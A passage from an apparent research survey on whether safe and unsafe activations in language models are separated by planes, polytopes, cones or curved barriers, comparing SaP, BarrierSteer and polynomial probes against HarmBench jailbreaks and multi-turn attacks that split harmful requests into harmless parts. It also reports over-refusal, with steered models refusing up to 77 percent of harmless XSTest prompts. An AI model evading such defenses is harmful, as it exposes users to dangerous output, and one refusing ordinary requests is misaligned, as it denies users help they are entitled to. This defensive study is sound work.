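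Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, start from the same kind of decision process but bound the cost of each response. They add the remaining budget to the state. With a budget of 1, no discounting and three tokens that cost 0.4 each, the remaining budget falls to 0.6, then 0.2, then −0.2. Once it reaches zero, the method assigns a very large penalty, so a harmless response cannot offset a harmful one. Ji and colleagues prove that a policy solving this modified problem at finite cost stays within budget with probability one.

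The third token in this example breaks the limit only because of the two before it. The safety test therefore depends on a running total that the method keeps separately, as well as on where the current activation lies. The proof also takes the cost function as given, so its guarantee is only as good as that function's measure of harm. The method searches over possible continuations, and it produced safe responses 91 percent of the time with one 7-billion-parameter model and 100 percent with another that already had safety training.

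### Fitting the facets

SaP does not apply its inequalities to the activation h directly. It first computes features with a "concept encoder", a linear layer followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

z = ReLU(Wh + b).

The encoder is meant to pull apart concepts that the activation mixes together, so that each facet can respond to fewer of them. With K facets, the safe set contains every activation whose features satisfy

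φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

This set is a polytope in the space of z, but because of the ReLU, the corresponding set of activations may not be convex.

Every token gets the label of its text, so the activation at a harmless word in a harmful answer counts as unsafe. Training adjusts the encoder and the facets together and does not change the language model's weights.

The two labels make different demands. A safe example has to satisfy every inequality, while an unsafe one only has to break at least one. Let s(z) be the largest of the K values φₖ·z − ξₖ, which is positive exactly when z is outside the polytope. With a safety margin m, the core of such a loss is

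max(0, m + s(z)) for safe examples and max(0, m − s(z)) for unsafe ones.

Suppose the facets are z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 1, and the margin is 0.2. A safe example at (0.5, 0.9) is inside but only 0.1 from the second facet, so it adds a loss of 0.1. An unsafe example at (0.2, 1.5) is outside the second facet by 0.5, which is more than the margin, so it adds no loss. An unsafe example at (0.7, 0.4) is still inside, 0.3 from the first facet, which is the nearer one. Its loss is that 0.3 plus the margin, or 0.5, and training pushes the first facet inward.

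In this form of the loss, each unsafe example mainly trains the facet that is closest to detecting it. A facet that starts out detecting some privacy leaks will therefore tend to get better at detecting privacy leaks. One facet could also end up detecting all the unsafe examples, so SaP adds an entropy term that rewards spreading them over the facets.

### Steering with the polytope

SaP uses 100 steps of gradient descent to correct an activation that breaks an inequality. These steps may not bring the activation inside the polytope, so even the mathematical constraint holds only approximately. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SaP for the computation this search requires at every correction, for its restriction to linear boundaries, and because it may need retraining when someone adds a constraint.

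Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with a multilayer perceptron, a small general-purpose neural network whose boundary can take almost any shape. The perceptron classified texts at least as well as the polytope but worked less well for steering. A likely reason is that gradient descent can lower a flexible classifier's score by moving the activation to a region where the classifier had no training data and is wrong. Flat facets make this less likely, because each one pushes the features in the same direction wherever they start. If that explanation is right, a polytope can be better for steering even where it describes the true boundary less accurately.

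### Results against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP with attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and methods for getting models to answer them. The table gives the average attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced harmful output.

| Model | No defense | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
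| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

What the models wrote improved greatly, and they kept their scores on standard ability tests. However, an attacker who knows about the polytope may succeed more often.

The average attack success rates hide two problems. On Qwen2, nearly all of the remaining 11.81 percent comes from one attack, which still succeeded every time, while SaP stopped almost everything else. On Ministral, some of the steered outputs were incoherent. Incoherent outputs don't count as successful attacks, so the 3.25 percent rate is low partly because SaP broke some answers. Ordinary ability tests would reveal little of this damage, since few of their questions should trigger a correction.

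The concept encoder was essential on Ministral. Across seven attacks, the average success rate was 1.7 percent with the encoder and 51.5 percent without it. The undefended model's rate on the same attacks was about 47.9 percent, so half-spaces fitted directly to the activations gave no protection. The problem could have been the placement of the flat boundaries or the way activations were moved toward them. Either way, SaP's success on this model supports a polytope in a learned feature space, not in activation space itself.

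Chen and colleagues also varied the number of facets from 1 to 60. The defense improved up to roughly 20 to 30 facets and then leveled off, so within this method a single plane was less effective than several, even with the encoder.

The facets also specialized by type of harm, although SaP had no access to the categories during training. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to learn how models represent safety. The entropy term makes some specialization likely, but nothing in the loss requires the facets to match categories that people recognize. The match suggests that the model already represents different harms separately, though it is evidence only about what can be read from the model's activations.

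### Two planes for each kind of harm

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) tested how many planes a polytope needs for each kind of harm. They trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 categories of harmful answers in the BeaverTails dataset. When the planes started in random directions on Qwen2 1.5B, the best number ranged from 5 for child abuse to 25 for hate speech. Many of the planes were redundant. In categories such as violence, adding planes put each unsafe example on the wrong side of more of them but left accuracy about the same.

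They then replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. It resembles SaP's encoder but also has to reconstruct the original activation from the features, which discourages it from throwing information away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the sparse autoencoder on all the activations.
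2. Group the unsafe examples into clusters in its feature space.
3. Start one plane from each cluster, facing the cluster's center.
4. Train the planes and the autoencoder together.

With this method, two planes were the best choice in 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of roughly 95 to 99 percent. One of the remaining categories needed three planes, and the other had no reported result. Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

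The finding that two planes were best leaves open whether one would have done as well. The researchers chose the number of clusters, and so of planes, using the silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other one. The score needs at least two clusters, so the procedure could never have chosen a single plane. The search from random directions also began at two. The result therefore shows only that more than two clusters did not separate the unsafe examples more cleanly.

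It is also unclear how much the sparse autoencoder contributed to the accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B, because the researchers did not run a comparison with random starting directions on that model. Starting from clusters found without the autoencoder gave similar accuracy but needed about 30 planes in some categories. On the smaller Qwen2 model, where the researchers did compare the two, the autoencoder sometimes gave fewer planes but lower accuracy than random directions. For child abuse, accuracy was 83.3 percent with the autoencoder and two planes, and 93.1 percent with five planes from random directions.

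Two planes per category is also compatible with the 20 to 30 facets that SaP needed for all categories together. When Uehara and colleagues trained one model on all 14 categories, they gave it 36 constraints, the sum of the numbers their procedure had chosen for each category. The flatness also comes partly from training, because the autoencoder continues to change while the planes train and can straighten a boundary that is curved in the original activations.

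All these accuracies come from BeaverTails examples like those in the training data, and Uehara and colleagues did not test attacks or steering. A small test of their polytope as a filter for Qwen2 1.5B, with 482 prompts, was less encouraging. Adding the polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, but lowered the share of helpful prompts answered from 96.5 to 89.3 percent. A separate 8-billion-parameter filter that checked the model's outputs blocked slightly fewer harmful prompts, 83.0 percent, but let through 95.5 percent of helpful ones. The polytope was faster, taking 0.18 milliseconds per check compared with about 60 for the separate filter.

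### Cones of unsafe states

With a half-space constraint, every state beyond the boundary counts as unsafe, however far to the side it lies. If the unsafe states spread out from a point in a narrow range of directions, a cone fits them more tightly. Uehara and colleagues therefore tried constraints that each enclose an unsafe region in a cone. A state counts as safe if it lies outside all the cones.

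Each cone has a tip a, which need not be at the origin, an axis with unit direction v, and an angle α between the axis and the side. A point z is unsafe if the direction from the tip to z is within α of the axis, which is the case when

(z − a)·v − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0.

At α = 90° the cosine is zero, and the constraint reduces to the inequality for a half-space. A flat facet is therefore the widest case of the cone constraint, and training can set the angle.

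Suppose the unsafe states fill a cone in the plane with its tip at (1, 0), extending 45° to either side of an axis that points right. The point (3, 1) is about 27° off the axis as seen from the tip, so it is unsafe. The point (3, 3) is about 56° off, so it is safe, although an unsafe half-space x ≥ 1 would also include it. By symmetry, (3, −3) is safe too. But the midpoint of these two safe points, (3, 0), lies on the axis and is unsafe, so the safe region is not convex.

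When a cone is narrower than a half-space, the safe set is no longer convex, and the average of two safe states can be unsafe. If the safe set is a polytope, this cannot happen within the polytope's own feature space.

The trained angles are not clear evidence for either shape. Categories such as child abuse and self-harm had angles of about 50°, while most others were between 70° and 90°, close to flat. The cones were also hard to train. With simpler training schedules they tended to widen to 90°, and accuracy for drug abuse fell to 53.5 percent in one case. Uehara and colleagues attribute this to poorly placed axes, which make widening the cone the easiest way to reduce the loss. They got better results by training the axis first, then the angle, and then both.

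Cones barely improved accuracy when each category had its own model. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, 12 categories have results for both shapes with the autoencoder's starting directions. The cone was more accurate in five, the polytope in five, and they tied in two. The largest difference was 1.7 percentage points, in the cone's favor, for child abuse. All the others were half a point or less.

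In the single model for all 14 categories, the cone reached 95.6 percent and the polytope 94.0 percent. Uehara and colleagues partly attribute the polytope's lower score to the unequal lengths of its directions, which ranged from 4.9 to 17.3 and so gave some facets more weight than others in training. The cone's directions all had length 1.

Their results with cylinder constraints support this explanation. In 27 of the 36 constraints, the radius shrank to exactly zero, and only one kept a meaningful size. With zero radius, a cylinder constraint reduces to 0 ≤ v·z ≤ ξ, the strip between two parallel planes. The trained classifier was therefore very nearly a polytope, with unit-length directions and up to twice as many facets, and it reached 95.0 percent. It closes more than half of the gap between the ordinary polytope and the cone without any curvature. The ordinary polytope missed the fewest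 unsafe examples but raised the most false alarms, so a developer who worries mainly about misses might still prefer it.

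## The view that the boundary is curved

A boundary that is flat at one layer is generally curved at the layers before it. On this view, flatness is a special case that may hold at some layers and fail at others. A flexible boundary can also form a plane or a polytope when that shape fits the data, so allowing curvature never worsens the best possible fit to the training examples. However, a flexible boundary needs more data and can behave oddly in regions without any. The important practical questions are how much curvature helps on new prompts and whether a curved boundary is useful for steering.

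### What plots of activations can show

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) made two-dimensional plots of activations from six models in three families, using principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. From these plots, they concluded that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional, in ways that vary by architecture and layer.

PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. If a line separates two groups in a PCA plot, a plane separates them in the full space. But a plane may also separate groups that no line separates in the plot, because PCA may have discarded the separating direction. Suppose the safe points fill a disk of radius 1 in the coordinates x and y, the unsafe points lie on a circle of radius 2 around it, and a third coordinate equals (x² + y²)/10. PCA keeps x and y, so the plot shows a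 disk inside a ring, which no line can separate. The third coordinate is at most 0.1 for safe points and 0.4 for unsafe ones, so a plane at 0.25 separates them in the full space.

The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are even less informative about whether the boundary is flat. They try to keep near neighbors together and distort the rest of the space to do so, so a straight line in activation space may be curved in the plot. The boundary could be flat even if the plot shows a curved pattern, or curved even if the plot shows two tidy clusters. Such plots are useful for spotting subgroups or comparing layers. Testing whether the boundary is curved requires fitting a linear and a nonlinear classifier to the same data and comparing them on held-out data.

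### Adding curvature one order at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, made this comparison for harmful prompts. They average a prompt's activations over all its tokens at one layer to get a vector z, then compute a polynomial score:

score(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k running from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64.

The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The terms with k = 2 depend on pairs of coordinates, those with k = 3 on triples, and so on. A single second-order term is enough to handle the example of the record that only its owner may see. If u gives the requester minus the owner, r − o, then (r − o)² is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't, so a threshold at ½ separates the two cases, which no plane could do.

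A general second-order term in 4,096 dimensions needs a weight for every pair of coordinates, or almost 17 million weights. Using the squares of projections onto 64 directions instead cuts this to about 262,000. The terms are trained one order at a time, with earlier terms frozen, so a developer can stop at any order or compute the higher-order terms only for prompts where the lower ones give an uncertain result.

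The data came from WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade a filter. The table gives F1 on the test prompts as a percentage. The neural network has about as many parameters as the fifth-order polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Second-order only | Neural network | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
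| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

Going from a plane to a fifth-order surface added between 0.04 and 1.35 points, and scores often did not rise steadily as the order increased. When only uncertain prompts went on to the higher orders, accuracy was often about the same as for the full polynomial, with little more compute than the linear probe needed. Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains for some categories of harm, with accuracy up to 10 percent higher than that of linear probes on certain models.

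The second-order probe in the table has no linear term and scores a prompt by ‖Az‖², where A is a learned matrix. It classifies a prompt as harmless when ‖Az‖² ≤ t for some threshold t. This condition defines a convex region, an ellipsoid that extends infinitely in any direction that A maps to zero. The probe came within 0.1 points of the fifth-order polynomial on Gemma 3 and beat it on Llama 3.2. So on those two models, the harmless region can be convex with almost no loss in performance compared with the fifth-order polynomial.

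For Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the polynomial's gain over the linear probe was larger on prompts held back from the training collection than on the separate test set. For the other two models, it was smaller. Qwen3's gain was 1.85 points on the held-back prompts and 0.04 on the test set. Every probe, flat or curved, scored between 9 and 14 points lower on the test set than on the held-back prompts, a far larger difference than any gain from curvature.

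### How BarrierSteer works

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses curved boundaries to steer. It borrows the control barrier function from control theory, where engineers use it to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits. Each barrier bₖ is a small neural network that turns an activation into one number, and the safe set is

{h : bₖ(h) ≥ 0 for every k}.

Training applies the same requirements to safe and unsafe examples as it does for the polytope. The default is four barriers of five layers each. For Qwen2 1.5B, these have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million.

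To steer with several barriers at once, the method merges them into one smooth function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h)).

B never exceeds the smallest barrier value, so every barrier is satisfied when B ≥ 0. If two barriers have the values 1 and 3, then B is about 0.87 with κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 with κ = 100. A small κ therefore makes B stricter than the barriers it combines.

At each token, the method checks the barriers and does nothing if all of them are non-negative. Otherwise it looks at the step u from the previous token's activation hₜ₋₁ to the current one hₜ, and replaces it with the nearest step that satisfies

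g·u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0,

where g is the gradient of B at hₜ, the direction in which B rises fastest, and α sets the strength. This has an exact solution, so there is no search:

h′ = hₜ + g · max(0, −αB(hₜ) − g·(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)) / ‖g‖².

Suppose B is flat, with the value 1 at the previous token and −2 at the current one, and α = 0.1. The correction must bring B to at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 above its value at the previous token, so the corrected activation has the value 1.2 and is safe. If the two values are −2 and −3 instead, B must rise by 0.3 from the previous token, to −1.7, and the activation is still outside the safe region. Even a tiny α has a strong effect in the first case, because B cannot fall below its value at the previous token.

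The theorem behind the method covers an idealized version in which the activation moves continuously. In that version, an activation that starts inside the safe set stays there, and if it starts outside, its violation shrinks exponentially. Both results are about B, which is learned, so the guarantee depends on the barriers capturing what people mean by safety. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this, and finite data cannot ensure it. Later layers can also produce harmful text from an activation that satisfies every barrier.

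### Static attacks and the retest of SaP

Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer and SaP on the same 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on 80 others. The table gives the average success rate across nine static attacks, which are prepared without regard to the defense.

| Model | No defense | SaP, retested | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% |
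| Ministral 8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% |

These are very good results for BarrierSteer, but they are a poor measure of what curvature contributes, because the two methods also differ in their steering rule. SaP did much better in its original tests, partly because harmful requests from its training data could reappear in those tests with different attack strings. Chen and colleagues had also adjusted the penalty for a broken constraint to each model, using 4 for Llama 2, 0.25 for Ministral and 10 for Qwen2, whereas the retest used 2 throughout. Tran and colleagues did vary this penalty on Gemma 2, but it made little difference.

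BarrierSteer's own strength also varied between models. The paper states α = 0.01, but its results for every model except Qwen2 match the ablation results for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, static attacks on Ministral succeeded 8.57 percent of the time, with large differences between training runs.

The method adds 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects, compared with 191 for SaP. It is faster because it has an exact solution, which flat barriers also allow.

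### Curved and flat barriers under the same rule

Tran and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in which only the barriers differed. For each of 14 categories of harm in WildGuardMix, they trained one neural barrier and one linear barrier on the same activations from Qwen2 1.5B. They then combined the 14 barriers of each kind in three ways and counted harmful responses to 1,120 new prompts. Without steering, 22.77 percent of responses were harmful.

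| How the barriers combine | Neural | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function B | 0.86% | 2.89% |
| All 14 constraints solved together | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Only the two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% |

Neural barriers did better than linear ones under every rule for combining barriers. With the smooth function, neural barriers allowed about 10 harmful responses and linear barriers about 32, though the linear barriers still achieved nine-tenths of the reduction. The combining rule mattered more than the barriers' shape, since linear barriers with the best rule easily beat neural ones with the worst.

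Each of the 14 linear barriers defines a half-space, so together they define a safe set that is a polytope, and merging them into B keeps it convex. The experiment therefore compares a convex region with one that can take any shape. It doesn't control for barrier size, since each neural barrier has 5.9 million parameters and each linear one has 1,537.

The settings also favor the neural barriers a little. Tran and colleagues tested neural barriers at several values of κ and report harmful rates from 0.71 to 9.02 percent. For linear barriers they report only κ = 0.01, the value used in the main result. With 14 barriers of equal value, a κ this small puts B about 264 below them (ln 14 divided by 0.01). Unless the barriers' outputs are in the hundreds, every activation then counts as deeply unsafe under B, and any single alarm triggers a very large correction. A correction that large may stop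 harmful output by making the model refuse everything or write nonsense, and the experiment did not measure over-refusal.

### What stronger correction costs

Tran and colleagues did measure these side effects for the HarmBench barriers on the same model. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and MMLU is the broad knowledge test, on which random guessing would score about 25 percent.

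| Strength α | Static attack success | XSTest prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 28.0% | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 29.4% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 60.1% | 50.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.00% | 74.1% | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.00% | 76.9% | 37.8 |

Static attacks had almost stopped working at the weakest setting, so the extra strength helped only against attacks fitted to the defended model. The comparison of neural and linear barriers used α = 1, the strength at which this model refused more than three-quarters of harmless prompts.

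BarrierSteer changes an activation only when a barrier is negative, so α would not affect the MMLU score if the learned safe set contained the activations of ordinary exam questions. The score fell, so the barriers must have raised false alarms on harmless text, though these did little damage while the corrections were gentle. The same pattern was much weaker on Llama 2, where over-refusal rose only from 42 to 49 percent over the same range of strengths. On Qwen2, at least, the curved region stops attacks but does not accurately outline safe behavior.

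### Why a better classifier steered worse

In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a multilayer perceptron was a better classifier than SaP but a worse guide for steering. It had as many parameters as SaP and used the same steering procedure. The attack rates below are averages over the eight static attacks in their tests.

| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, network | Attacks, no defense | Attacks, polytope | Attacks, network |
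|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.24% | 97.28% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 90.82% | 92.90% | 50.2% | 1.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 83.96% | 87.56% | 18.5% | 0.8% | 5.9% |

On Llama 2, the network was six points more accurate than the polytope but barely protected the model. BarrierSteer's networks steer well, so something other than curvature must explain this failure.

One difference is the training loss. Chen and colleagues trained their network with cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the scores of the two classes apart even after the network classifies them correctly, so the probability saturates. At a probability of 0.999, its slope is a thousandth of the slope of the underlying score, so a procedure that tries to lower the probability has almost no gradient to follow. The loss for BarrierSteer's barriers stops pushing once an example is on the correct side by the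 required margin.

The steering rule probably matters more. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it barely moves an activation where the classifier is nearly level. BarrierSteer divides by the squared length of the gradient, which makes the step longer where the slope is gentler. If a barrier with a slope of 0.1 has to rise by 0.2, BarrierSteer's rule moves the activation by 2 units, which is enough if the slope stays constant. A hundred steps of plain gradient descent with step size 0.01 move it by 0.1 units, and the barrier rises by only 0.01. Such small movements would explain why steering with the network had almost no effect on so many attacks, though moving activations into regions without training data could have the same result.

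The training data also differed. Chen and colleagues trained on the three most effective attacks for each model, while Tran and colleagues used all nine static attacks, with about 2.75 million labeled activations per model. Broad coverage matters more for a flexible network than for a polytope, because the network's slope can point in any direction in regions the data don't cover.

Another experiment on Gemma 2 supports the emphasis on the steering rule. Tran and colleagues still used their neural barrier to decide when to steer, but steered by adding a fixed difference-in-means vector. Static attacks then succeeded 18.17 percent of the time, compared with 19.50 percent with no defense and zero with the full method. Nearly all of the full method's protection therefore came from its steering rule.

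The two papers suggest that the better shape depends on the rule. With gradient descent, flat facets in a learned feature space did far better than a curved classifier, but with the exact rule, curved barriers did somewhat better than flat ones. Neither team tried SaP's encoder and facets with the exact rule, which would show how much of the curved barriers' advantage remains.

### The gain at equal data and size

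The fairest comparison for reading activations is Chen and colleagues' test on BeaverTails, which trained the polytope and a neural network of nearly the same size on the same activations. With all 14 categories combined, the network reached 83.9 percent accuracy on Llama 2, 83.9 on Ministral and 83.1 on Qwen2. The polytope reached 82.2, 82.2 and 80.3, and a single facet reached 81.2, 80.2 and 79.5. The network, whose boundary can take any shape, therefore beat a single facet by less than four points on every model. Both versions of the polytope include SaP's nonlinear encoder, so a plane fitted directly to the activations might do worse than the single facet. Oldfield and colleagues tested such planes, and their fifth-order polynomial beat them by less than 1.5 points despite having many more parameters.

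For steering, the best estimate of what curvature adds comes from Qwen2 1.5B, where harmful output was 2.89 percent with a linear barrier and 0.86 percent with a neural one. The two barriers had equal data but differed greatly in size. Qwen2 may also understate the value of curvature, because Chen and colleagues found that flat facets fitted directly to its activations worked as well as facets with the encoder, letting through 0.4 percent of static attacks compared with 0.8. On Ministral, flat facets without the encoder gave no protection. Comparing neural and linear barriers on Ministral, at a strength that leaves harmless prompts alone, would therefore be a much harder test for flat boundaries.

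## The view that no fixed region separates safe from unsafe

A model's explanation of how a piece of malware hides from antivirus software is as useful to a criminal preparing a break-in as it is to an analyst who has permission to investigate one. People who doubt that there is a fixed safe region consider such cases typical. They argue that safety depends on the text, the intention behind it and the setting in which someone uses the answer, and that a single activation need not contain all three.

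The view has two versions, which need different evidence. In the missing-information version, the model never receives the facts that determine whether its behavior is safe, so its activations cannot reflect them. In the shifting-boundary version, the activations contain those facts, but the boundary between safe and unsafe lies in a different place in each setting.

### Facts that the model never receives

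In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor defend the missing-information version with the example of phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes the same point about models that take actions. A command to delete a file can be what the user wanted or a security violation, depending on who authorized it and why.

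This argument is conclusive when the model's input is identical in both cases. A model computes a prompt's activations from its input tokens, so identical inputs give identical activations at every layer. Any region, whatever its shape, contains both the analyst's request and the criminal's, or neither. If 1 in 100 people who send the request is a criminal, a filter must either let that person through or block the other 99. A person who saw only the text would face the same limit, so the geometry of activations doesn't cause it.

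A filter can still estimate the chance of harm from the text and block a request when the expected harm outweighs the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this trade-off for nude images. They think a model should refuse all requests for them because it cannot determine whether the person shown consented, but they don't think refusing all requests for emails would be worthwhile. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. A fixed region could therefore capture reasonable decisions under uncertainty, even if some of those decisions lead to harm.

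Whether an answer is safe can also depend on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores for a model's health and financial advice, assigned with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. For health advice to users with few vulnerabilities, the two scores were nearly the same, at about 5 out of 7. For highly vulnerable users, the score was about a point lower when it took their circumstances into account, even when the prompts included details that such users might realistically disclose.

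Often, though, the prompt reveals its purpose. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of prompts, each of which asks for help with one task for a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. The right response changes with the purpose, and the wording shows why. Models differ in how consistently they take the purpose into account. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B were about equally safe on average, but GPT-5.4 more often gave safe answers to all three versions of a task. For prompts like these, the model lacks the information it needs only when the user lies about the purpose.

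### Harmful projects split into harmless questions

A harmful project can also consist of ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general. If a user asks each question in a separate conversation, each activation reflects only one of them. Within a single conversation, attention can carry information forward from earlier questions, so the latest activation could in principle reflect the whole project.

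Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested this with 450 conversations that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, along with 450 benign conversations. They trained a linear probe on the change in activation from one turn to the next, then added up its scores. If aₖ is the activation after turn k and w is the probe's direction, the total after t turns is

Σₖ w·(aₖ − aₖ₋₁) = w·aₜ − w·a₀.

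The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the starting activation and the latest one. In all six models tested, accuracy passed 80 percent after three turns and peaked above 90 percent. The difference between these two activations therefore held much of the relevant information about the conversation. An attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts would defeat this method.

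### Shared directions in weights and activations

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, for a set of directions that encodes only safety. Most of their experiments concern weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless, and ranked the directions of this difference by how much each contributes to it. If the top directions encode safety, training that makes the model harmful should depend on them more than training that teaches it math.

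They trained the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the chosen directions. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B when they kept half the directions. Another model graded harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the weight change kept | Math accuracy after math training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
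| None (aligned model) | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Half of the directions of a random matrix | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

The top directions made both kinds of training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are not specific to safety and that any change along them has a large effect, good or bad. In this model, however, their advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for math accuracy. The top half carried 52 percent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21 to 25 percent for random directions. For math accuracy, the figures were 60 and 50 percent.

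They also tried to remove harm selectively by training models on a mixture of 80 percent math and 20 percent harmful data, then deleting the part of the weight change along the top directions. This lowered math accuracy more than deleting random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. When they compared the main directions of the weight changes, those from alignment and harmful training were never the most similar pair, although both affect safety.

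The last experiment turned to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets through the models: math problems, harmful questions from BeaverTails, and statements from ToxiGen, a collection about toxic language. They recorded the activation at the last generated token. For each dataset and layer, they found the smallest set of perpendicular directions that contained a chosen share of the activations' energy, meaning the sum of their squared lengths. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these directions for two datasets, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers, the overlap is

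‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical or one contains the other. Random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. With 100 and 200 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, that is about 0.05.

The subspaces for the math and harmful prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems, and sometimes they overlapped less. This pattern held in averages over layers between 65 and 90 percent of the models' depth, and in layer-by-layer results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In that model, it also held when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the math problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

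They conclude that safety is entangled with general ability. Useful and harmful prompts activate the same main directions, and the weight directions that most influence safety also influence useful skills. They therefore expect defenses that filter or project out harmful directions to reduce usefulness by a comparable amount.

### Why shared directions do not rule out a plane

Ponkshe and colleagues go further and describe their results as inconsistent with linear separability, but the results don't support that conclusion. Their main activation experiment compared math problems with harmful questions and toxic language. Even a crude word filter could mostly separate these kinds of text, so a plane can almost certainly separate their activations.

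The overlap measure depends on the directions in which activations extend, but not on where they lie along those directions. A harmful activation at (1, 0) and a harmless one at (−1, 0) span the same line, so their overlap is 1, although the line x = 0 separates them. Like a PCA plot, the measure can also miss a separating direction along which the activations vary little.

Suppose activations have three coordinates. In both groups, x and y vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The third coordinate, z, averages 0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The energy of each coordinate is its average square, which is 100 for x, 100 for y and 0.26 for z. In both groups, the smallest subspace that keeps 99 percent of the energy contains x and y but not z, so the overlap between the two subspaces is 1. The plane z = 0 still separates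 the groups almost perfectly, because each group's mean is five standard deviations away from it. If we keep enough energy to include z, both subspaces fill the whole space and their overlap is still 1.

Low overlap does not guarantee separability either. If the harmful points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the harmless points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), the overlap is 0, but no line separates the groups because they share a midpoint, as in the record example.

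*DeepSight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing model safety, draws a similar conclusion from a different measure. One Mistral model had a low score for the separation between the centers of its safe and harmful activations, and the paper infers that neither a linear nor a nonlinear boundary could divide them. But in the example above, a plane separates the two groups even though their centers are only 1 unit apart and the points spread over tens of units.

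Held-out prompts provide a more direct test. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports that directions fitted on some prompts separated other harmful and harmless prompts in all 14 models in its main check. Separation was weakest in Qwen 2.5 3B, which Ponkshe and colleagues also studied.

A plane can also keep separating harmful from harmless prompts after the model's behavior changes. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes trained on intact Llama models still had an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997 after fine-tuning had damaged the models' safety. Base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their aligned versions, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found harmful and harmless prompts easy to tell apart in three versions of Llama 3 8B whose outputs differed in safety. These planes therefore mostly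 detect what the prompt is about, which the model learns before safety training, rather than whether the model will respond safely.

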